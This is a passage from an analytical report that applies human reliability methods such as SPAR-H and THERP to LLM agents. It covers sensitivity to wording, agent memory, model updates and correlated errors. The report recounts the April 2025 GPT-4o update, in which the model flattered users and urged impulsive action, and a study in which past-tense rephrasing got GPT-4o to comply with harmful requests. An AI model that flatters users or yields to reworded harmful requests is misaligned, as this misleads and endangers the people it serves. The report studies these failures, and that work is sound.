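The contrast between tool faults and wording is weaker than it looks. The test program made 20 percent of tool calls fail, but according to the outline of its code, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. A failure reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens in about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). Even an agent that made 20 calls per run would meet a fault in only about a third of its runs, whereas every run in the wording test began with a reworded instruction.

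By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that making the first tool call fail every time lowered accuracy by roughly 30 percent, while typos and rewordings lowered it by less than 5 percent. Misleading information about the tools, such as a wrong description of the correct tool, lowered it the most, by roughly 40 percent.

Their 21 models were mostly small, and their 199 tasks needed only a single request to a tool, so there were no later steps for a misreading to affect. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they don't support a general rule that agents handle broken tools better than new wording. To compare the two conditions, an analyst has to estimate how often each occurs in the real job.

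### Is the scoring to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. In many multiple-choice tests, the scoring program counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, rather than checking a written response. Relabelling the options can therefore change the score of a model that can answer the question correctly.

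They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The models that Janeiro and colleagues trained show the same effect. The English and Spanish models were 5.3 points apart when a program compared probabilities, but scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent when they wrote the answers themselves.

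Much of the early evidence, including some of the most dramatic figures, therefore probably exaggerates the problem. But a stable average can hide many changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27 percent, they were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, the hardest science test, that share was 48 percent. Hua and colleagues take the 73 percent as a sign of stability, but it's less reassuring for an analyst who has to know whether an agent will carry out one particular procedure.

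Agent tasks scored by outcome are a better test of the argument. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the correct one, so the wording of the agent's answer doesn't matter. Most leading models lost little accuracy there when the customer's request was informal. GAIA requires a near-exact match with a reference answer, and several models did much worse on its reworded questions. Rigid scoring could explain this difference, since an informal version of a question might drop a request for a particular format.

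Another explanation, from Rabanser and colleagues, is that a booking system limits the damage from a misreading because it allows only a few valid actions, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can start a different search. Both explanations fit the results. Regrading the GAIA answers by meaning would show how many of the failures were real.

Sometimes rewording an instruction causes an error in the software around the model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a program, called a gate, that compared each request with a list of steps and blocked requests for steps that were not yet due. Rewording the requests made no measurable difference to a Qwen3 agent without the gate but made it less reliable with the gate. The main reason was that the program that matched requests to steps matched "the major equipment acquisition" to the wrong equipment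 step.

Wording may also affect the details of an agent's behaviour more than its general pattern. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), researchers told agents in four different ways that they could do as they liked or had no task. Each model behaved in broadly the same way under all four wordings.

### How wording affects people

People also make errors because of wording, but usually for reasons a careful editor could find. In 1965 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis described a sign beside a lift with instructions to walk up one floor and down two floors "for improved elevator service". Some readers thought they had to walk to another floor to catch the lift. The sign was meant to get people to take the stairs if they were going up only one floor or down only two. Analysts who use SPAR-H can rate a procedure as poor because they can recognise such wording by reading it.

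Survey researchers have found large effects from much subtler changes. In an American survey that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 54 percent of those with an opinion wanted the country to "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75 percent said it should not "allow" them, although the two answers are logically equivalent. Framing can have an even larger effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When Tversky and Kahneman described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when they described it as one in which 400 people would die.

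Wording affects people too, but they react to different things than models do. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", and deaths draw more attention than survivors. In 2024 Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues gave language models survey questions whose wording is known to affect people's answers. The models mostly didn't show the same pattern as people, and their answers also changed with typos that didn't significantly change people's answers.

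People can slow down when a text is hard to read. Keith Rayner and colleagues found in 2006 that people read sentences about 11 percent more slowly when the inner letters of the words were jumbled. An agent that misreads a garbled instruction may carry on at its usual speed, so a supervisor would see no hesitation to warn them of the error.

### The same instructions for people and models

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) make a rare direct comparison between models and people. They took existing instructions for rating answers, conversations and summaries and had Claude 3 Opus reword each set four times, for five versions of each. For example, one version asked whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They gave the same versions to five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, and to ten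 professional annotators, who rated 650 items between them.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which extends Cohen's κ to more than two raters:

| Raters and instructions | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Models, same wording each time | 0.89 |
| Annotators, different wordings | 0.80 |
| Models, different wordings | 0.40 |
| Models, same wording, with random choice of words | 0.39 |

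The third figure is an average over models and types of rating. The paper's summary gives a lower one, 0.24. Rewording lowered the models' agreement by about 0.5. The researchers estimate that it lowered the annotators' agreement by only 0.07, and an earlier study of people found a drop of 0.09.

The comparison probably makes people look somewhat more consistent than they are. An annotator could see the same item again under another wording, though never immediately afterwards, and might remember the first rating. A model has no memory of its earlier ratings. Memory seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, but a fairer test would use different people for each wording.

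For the last row of the table, the researchers kept the wording fixed but let the models pick their words partly at random, as most agents do. Agreement was just as low, so rewording was about as disruptive as ordinary randomness.

As in the study by Hua and colleagues, the average hid most of the changes. On three sets of items that people had already rated, model ratings matched human ratings about equally well overall under each of the five wordings. The wording mainly changed which items a model rated differently from people.

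### Treating wording as a sampled condition

Wording could have its own multiplier, like the quality of procedures in SPAR-H, if analysts could recognise a bad prompt by reading it. This may work for typos, because accuracy fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more of them, but it doesn't work for paraphrases. Subasic and colleagues found almost no relation between how similar two instructions were in meaning and how well the resulting ratings agreed, and no wording was best on every set of items. Asking a model to pick the best wording won't help either, since according to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models can write variants of a prompt but can't tell which will work.

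Testers can instead treat wording as something that varies from one job to the next, and sample it. Suppose an agent's success rates under five equally common wordings of a request are 98, 96, 94, 90 and 72 percent. The average is 90 percent, so the error probability is 10 percent. A tester who uses only one wording will report an error rate between 2 and 28 percent, depending on the wording. Running the same test a thousand times will make the estimate for that wording more precise, but it won't account for the other four.

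If the tester's own wording is the one with a 90 percent success rate, the agent's prompt robustness under Rabanser and colleagues' formula is exactly 1. The formula compares averages, so it can't show that one user in five has an error rate of 28 percent.

The typical error of an estimate from *W* randomly chosen wordings with *n* runs of each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{v}{Wn}}$$

where σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance of the success rate between wordings and *v* is the average variance between runs with the same wording. In the example, σ<sub>w</sub>² is 0.0088 and *v* is 0.0812. Suppose users phrase the request in many ways, which fall into five equally common groups with the success rates above. With a budget of 100 runs, the tester could divide them like this:

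| Wordings | Runs of each | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.8 percentage points |
| 5 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 |

Running 100 wordings once each gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't show which wordings are bad, because a single failure might be chance. *Brittlebench* has the same limit. It separates the variation in results due to the question from the variation due to the wording, and attributes about half to wording for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It describes these shares as upper limits because it ran each version only once. Running 20 wordings five times each would be a sensible compromise, since it loses little precision and gives some indication of which wordings cause failures.

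The error rate an analyst should use depends on who writes the instruction. If users write their own requests, the analyst should average over the wordings they actually use, sampling real requests rather than another model's paraphrases. Someone who knows the job should remove any that mean something different. If a plant sends the agent the same fixed text every time, the analyst needs only the error rate for that text, and the plant can test several versions and keep the best. A plant can also test and improve an operator's written procedure, but it can't run a crew through 20 versions a hundred times each.

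Wording also affects whether a retry succeeds. In the example, a request that has just failed probably had one of the worse wordings, so if the user repeats it word for word, it will fail again about 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a freshly chosen wording. An analyst who treats the two attempts as independent would expect both to fail in 1 percent of cases, but with identical wording both fail in 1.9 percent.

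Wording an instruction in several ways can also serve as a check during the work itself. Subasic and colleagues found that ratings matched people's better when they kept only those on which more than half of the wordings agreed. Part of that gain came from leaving out the difficult items, which doesn't help if every item needs a rating. But setting difficult cases aside could be useful in a plant when an action is risky. The agent could plan the job under three wordings without carrying anything out, and an operator could decide if the plans differ.

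## How does an agent gain experience, and what does a new version change?

Operators usually make fewer errors as they gain experience. In SPAR-H, a wrong diagnosis is ten times as likely when an operator has low experience, which the manual defines as less than six months of experience or training. The method's multipliers for experience depend heavily on judgement. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, the closest values in THERP only double a beginner's error probability, and experts chose SPAR-H's higher figures.

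An agent may have done a job many times, but this affects its next attempt only if engineers have built a way for earlier results to reach it. Its developer can also replace the whole model overnight, which has no equivalent in a human operator's career.

### How operators learn and forget

Operators learn routine tasks by repeating them, improving quickly at first and more slowly later. They can't learn to handle a reactor accident that way, so crews practise accidents in a simulator. US rules require reactor operators to repeat a requalification programme, which includes a written examination, at least every two years, and to take an operating test every year. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty.

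These rules exist because skills fade without use, some faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. After years of relying on automation, the pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many struggled with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Without the AI, these doctors found them in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the AI was introduced. The patients in the two periods may have differed, but an operator who supervises an agent could plausibly lose the skills needed to take over from it.

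People also learn from near misses if someone passes on the lesson. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and a misleading water-level reading led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to similar plants, but the warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979, when much the same sequence melted part of the core.

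### Learning from the context and from stored notes

A deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed, so its skills don't improve with practice or fade with disuse. Handling a cooling failure yesterday doesn't make it better prepared for one today, and it doesn't need retraining if it last handled one two years ago.

Within a run, an agent can learn a lot from its context. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. This learning disappears when the context is reset, unless something records it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gave coding agents a series of requests for the same project, shows the effect of this loss. In 1,111 of the 1,251 places where an agent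 broke something that had worked, the agent failed tests from requests it had handled earlier, and it no longer had the conversations from that work.

Engineers can give an agent a longer memory by storing records of earlier runs and adding the most similar ones to the context of each new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what such a memory should keep. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent succeeded:

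| What the memory kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every new run as well | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| New runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| New runs that matched the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored every run in memory did worse than agents that stored no new runs, because they tended to copy what they had done on similar tasks, including their errors, and then stored the copied errors as well. Checking each run against the right answer before storing it reduced failures by 8 to 26 percent, whereas SPAR-H allows a 50 percent reduction for an experienced operator. This check stood in for a careful human reviewer, and a plant would rarely have one who is always right. The main tests also used GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even at the time.

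A memory can store lessons, such as "check the cupboard before the drawer", instead of records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared the two in nine combinations of three newer open models and three simulated settings: household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Over ten rounds, the agents attempted training tasks and updated their memories, and the researchers then tested them on other tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents succeeded 40.6 percent of the time without memory, 49.0 percent with stored lessons and 53.5 percent with stored records. Agents with both succeeded at most 49.3 percent of the time.

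One possible reason is that an agent can relearn a wrong lesson after it has been deleted. Suppose that after one false alarm, an agent notes that a tank alarm is always false. On later runs it ignores the alarm, and usually nothing goes wrong. If an engineer deletes the note, the records of those runs remain, and the agent may draw the same lesson from them again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, but their only evidence for it is a statistical association between earlier and later lessons. Crews can pass on bad habits in the same way, but an engineer can search an agent's memory for wrong lessons.

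The best method kept the records, drew new guidance from them when a task called for it, and then discarded that guidance. It succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, so it failed about two thirds as often as the plain agent. When the researchers saved the guidance for later tasks instead, success fell in all four combinations they tried. For Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, it fell from 54.7 to 26.7 percent. This doesn't prove that errors were producing more errors, because saved guidance may also crowd more useful records out of a limited context.

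An analyst therefore can't give an agent credit for experience just because it has completed many runs. The credit has to depend on what its memory keeps and who checks it.

### When a better version fails at new tasks

Stored notes can survive an update, but the model that reads them changes. Suppose version A of an agent fails 5 percent of a plant's tasks and version B fails 4 percent, but B fails 3 percent that A passed:

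| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 92% | 3% |
| A fails | 4% | 1% |

B fails less often than A, but three quarters of its failures are on tasks that A got right. If supervisors had learned which tasks A got wrong and carefully checked all of them, they would have caught every one of A's failures. If they keep checking only those tasks after the update, they will miss failures on 3 percent of all tasks. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2019, when they found that making an AI system more accurate can make the people who work with it perform worse.

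Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a task that the old version passed and the new one fails a negative flip. They studied five updates of small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these. On multiple-choice questions, negative flips occurred mostly where the old model had shown low confidence, but on the programming problems, that confidence predicted them hardly better than chance. A tester therefore can't reliably identify in advance which tasks an update will break.

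Larger commercial models also lose correct answers. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with people's. The instructions stayed the same throughout:

| Update | Accuracy on the 2019 queries | Grades that changed from right to wrong, 2019 and 2020 queries |
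|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the last column as shares of the grades the old version got right, but the figures match their accuracy results only as shares of all grades. The change to GPT-5 mini therefore led to errors in almost half of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right. With a different method, in which the model scores a passage against a list of questions, the same update raised accuracy from 39.0 to 45.1 percent. An update can thus make grading better with one set of instructions and worse with another.

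Some of these losses may be ordinary variation between runs. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each of 10 percent of its tasks, two runs of the same version will appear to show a loss on 2.5 percent of all tasks, about the same share as in Gemini's latest update. Yu and colleagues switched off random word choice and found that average accuracy barely changed when they repeated the test, but changes to individual grades can cancel out in an average. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a better test, which runs 2,000 questions ten times on each version and counts a change in a question's success rate as real only if it is about twice as large as the typical random difference.

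An update can also disrupt the software around the model. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that one coding agent's success rate on a set of software repair tasks fell from 78.0 to 71.2 percent when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. A simpler agent's rate fell only from 76.8 to 75.6 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its answer in extra data. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) considers such format changes more likely than worse reasoning and easier to detect automatically.

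An early and famous study of this subject, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reported in July 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent between March and June, and that the share of its programs that ran as written had fallen from 52 to 10 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so neither was really checking. After Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent. The June version had also put formatting marks around its programs, which the scoring counted as errors, and this format change caused much of the alarm over the study. The model's behaviour had certainly changed, which can disrupt a plant as much as a loss of ability, but the first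 figures were weak evidence of what it could do.

Newer models usually succeed more often, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across models released over 24 months. Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence matches its results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A harmful change to a model can pass its developer's tests, as OpenAI's update of GPT-4o did. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI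 believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

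The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the flattery, because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of evidence that had probably encouraged the flattery in training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. In HRA terms, the trial depended on the training process it was checking, much as a trainer who taught a crew the wrong procedure would pass them for following it.

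OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company was sure something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when other results look good.

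### How much old evidence survives an update?

Examiners can requalify an operator by testing a sample of tasks, because the operator is the same person as last year. Someone who could read a pressure gauge then can almost certainly read one now. A new model version is more like a new graduate of the same school. The records of earlier graduates are informative, but no plant would accept them in place of examining the new one.

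*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes something similar for agents. When the model version changes, the plant would suspend the agent until it passed a new set of tests, with no exceptions for the riskiest uses. Testing an agent is much easier than testing an operator, since a tester can run thousands of tasks in a day and compare the results with the old version's. The plant can also keep the old version until the tests are complete, if the provider still offers it.

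*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of core tasks and earlier failures, which testers rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the documents change. In the example, version B passes four out of every five tasks that A failed, so it would look excellent on the earlier failures. None of B's new failures could appear there, because they are on tasks that A passed. Testers therefore need to include tasks that the old version always passed, as well as new tasks.

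They don't have to discard the old results completely. Suppose A failed 50 of 1,000 runs and B has so far failed 8 of 100. If A's runs count for nothing, the estimate for B is 8 percent, and if they count in full, it is 5.3 percent. The right weight depends on how much an update usually changes the error rate. If the typical change is τ and the old error rate is *p*, then *n* old runs are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \tau^2}$$

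runs of the new version. If earlier updates have typically changed the error rate by 2 percentage points, A's 1,000 runs count as 106, and the combined estimate for B is about 6.5 percent. A hundred thousand old runs would count as only 119, because no amount of data about A can show what the update changed.

To estimate τ, an analyst needs results from several earlier updates of a similar size, so Gemini's minor update and the change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini don't belong in the same average. The estimate is also an average over tasks, so a procedure that could cause an accident still needs its own tests.

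Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, warn that even if an analyst is sure a new version is no worse, treating it as if it were the old one can give too optimistic a result. As an invented example, suppose the evidence about the old version, A, leaves two equally likely possibilities, that it never fails or that it fails once in 10 runs. If the analyst assumes the same about the new version, B, then 100 runs without a failure almost rule out the second possibility, and B's expected failure rate drops to about 3 in a million. But suppose the update would have reduced a rate of one in 10 to one in 100. A version that fails once in 100 runs has a 37 percent chance of passing all 100 test runs, so the test no longer rules it out, and B's expected failure rate is about 2,700 in a million. The first estimate is about a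 thousand times too low because B may have improved just enough for its remaining fault to escape the test.

### One correction for every copy

An update can also fix every copy at once. OpenAI's change to the standing instructions took effect within days of the faulty release, whereas the warning from Davis-Besse had not reached Three Mile Island after a year and a half. A plant could add a sentence about misleading water-level readings to the prompt of every agent it runs.

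A correction that reaches every copy may still work only in cases like the one that prompted it. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion tested how well training to refuse harmful requests carries over to new wording. GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of direct requests. When they rephrased the requests as questions about the past, such as how people used to make a weapon, and tried each one 20 times, the model complied at least once for 88 percent of them. The extra attempts account for some of the difference. Further training on refusing past-tense requests largely closed the same gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that the original training had lacked such examples.

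Corrections to facts can be just as narrow. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues changed individual facts in models' weights and then asked the models about the consequences. For example, a model that learns the name of a man's new son should also know the name of the daughter's new brother. The editing methods often failed this test, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which some edits also made models worse on several unrelated tests.

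These are old models, and newer training methods may generalise better. A plant can check by testing each correction on related cases, in other wordings, and on tasks it should not affect. If testers rerun only the incident that led to the correction, they cannot tell a narrow repair from a general one.

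## What changes when the workers are identical copies?

Copies of a model share its faults and its corrections, so a plant that replaces ten operators with ten copies of one agent has the same strengths and weaknesses in all ten positions. This changes what an average error rate means and how much a second check helps.

### Differences between operators

Operators with the same training still differ in skill, so THERP puts a range around each human error probability. The nominal value is the median, and the bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles. For a routine step with a nominal probability of 0.003, the bounds are a factor of 3 either side, at 0.001 and 0.009. The range also covers differences in working conditions and the analyst's uncertainty. THERP assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so the mean in this example is about a quarter higher than the median.

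A plant can retrain a weak operator or pair them with a strong one, but identical copies all have the same ability. If three of ten copies fail at the same job, the cause lies in their contexts, the random choice of words or a fault in the service, and a replacement copy would be no better at the job. Copies are easier to test, because the plant can learn about all of them from a thousand runs of one, whereas examining one operator reveals little about the others.

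An estimate of one copy's error probability applies to every copy, but so does any error in that estimate. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely values for the error probability, 0.001 and 0.019, with an average of 0.01. If the values for two operators are independent, the probability that both fail at the same step is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Two copies must have the same value, so the probability that both fail is (0.001² + 0.019²) / 2, or about 1.8 in 10,000, even if nothing else links their failures. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan made this point about identical plant components in 1981, and nuclear analysts now call the effect the state-of-knowledge correlation.

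### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both score 90 percent on an ordinary benchmark and still fail in very different ways. One might fail a random tenth of its attempts, whatever the task, while the other always fails the same tenth of its tasks and never fails the rest.

| | Fails a random tenth of attempts | Always fails the same tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A new attempt after a failure | succeeds 90% of the time | fails again |
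| Two copies both fail a task | 1% | 10% |
| At least two of three copies fail a task | 2.8% | 10% |
| 100 plants give their copy the same task | about 10 failures | no failures or 100 |

The last row matters most to a company that runs the same agent everywhere. The company can expect a low, steady rate of failures from the agent in the left column. It may see none from the other agent for months, and then many at once when an unusual event gives every copy the same difficult task.

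Real agents lie between these extremes, and those with high outcome consistency are closer to the right-hand column. If an agent's chance of failure varies from task to task, with average *p* and variance σ², two copies given the same task both fail with probability

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \sigma^2$$

GPT-5 always passed about a third of METR's two-hour tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of failing each mixed task, two copies given the same task would both fail about 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if their failures were independent.

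Software engineers know this formula from a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee. They showed that programs written by separate teams will fail together more often than expected by chance if some inputs are harder than others for everyone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written independently by students at two universities. A million test cases produced far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Operators also find some tasks harder than others, so their failures aren't independent either. But unlike two identical copies, two operators may each have weak spots that the other lacks.

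### THERP's five levels of dependence

THERP has a way to adjust for shared failures. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, and each level has a formula for the chance that a second person fails after the first has failed. The table applies the formulas to two people who each fail once in 100 attempts:

| Dependence | Formula | Second person also fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
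| Zero | *p* | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

All five levels of dependence use the same equation, *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where the weight *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. At high dependence, a second person only halves the number of errors that get through.

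Under Sandia National Laboratories' guidance, an analyst chooses a level of dependence by considering how close two actions are in time and space, how closely their functions are related, and how similar the people are in status, training and responsibility. In the guidance's tax return example, dependence is high when someone checks a column of figures by adding it again from the top, because they are likely to repeat a mistake, and low when they add it from the bottom. A firm that prepares the return from the client's records depends completely on those records, and it can't catch a wrong but believable figure in them.

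The same guidance describes complete dependence between two people as unusual, and zero dependence as even more unusual. Two copies of a model have identical training, which suggests at least high dependence. Assuming complete dependence would be too pessimistic for an agent that often fails on one run and succeeds on the next.

The weights are weakly supported. According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weights were between 20 and 100 percent.

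Those estimates can't show that THERP's lower weights are wrong. Each comes from 12 to 16 students, one or two of whom failed both actions. Samples this small could hardly have revealed low dependence, because if five students fail the first action and just one of them also fails the second, the estimate is already 20 percent. The estimates also concern successive actions by one person, not actions by two people.

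### From shared causes to correlation

Engineers have a similar problem with hardware. Two backup pumps may both fail because the same crew fitted the same wrong seal. The beta-factor method, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^2$$

If each pump fails once in 100 demands and β is 0.1, both fail together in about 1.1 of every 1,000 demands. That is about 11 times as often as two independent pumps would, even though nine tenths of each pump's failures are independent of the other pump.

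For language models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the correlation between errors. If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that the second fails when the first has failed is ρ + (1 − ρ)*p*. This is THERP's equation with the correlation in place of the weight, so low, moderate and high dependence correspond to correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. With an error probability of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.3, the second model fails in about 31% of the cases where the first does, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels. A beta factor of 0.3 gives almost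 the same result.

This comparison is only illustrative. THERP's weights are judgments about people, beta factors describe equipment, and correlations near 0.3 come from language models that were wrong much more than 1% of the time. The correlation might be different for rarer errors.

The formula also shows how much a calculation can depend on assuming that errors are independent. In the earlier example of a person and an AI system looking for hazards, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses would raise the share of hazards that both miss from 8 to about 14 percent.

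### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Most studies of shared error compare different models, which should fail together less often than copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

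Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 models by ability and compared only those from different developers, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. If the trend continues, a plant that buys better agents will have fewer errors in total, but a second agent will miss a larger share of them.

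A majority vote among models is less reliable when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

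The majority vote still did ten percentage points better than the average model. If the 15 models had made their errors independently, a majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Flaws in the test explain a little of the shortfall. For example, one of the five questions that every model missed was about a document the models had not received.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each is right more often than not and they err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far panels of language models fall short of this. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For *k* judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent judges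 that would carry as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

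Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity isn't the main explanation, because even on sentences where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Panels of people were equivalent to 4 to 5.8. The estimate for people probably makes them look somewhat more independent than they are, because it draws each label at random from a common pool and so can't detect when two particular people share a habit.

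The number also depends on the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

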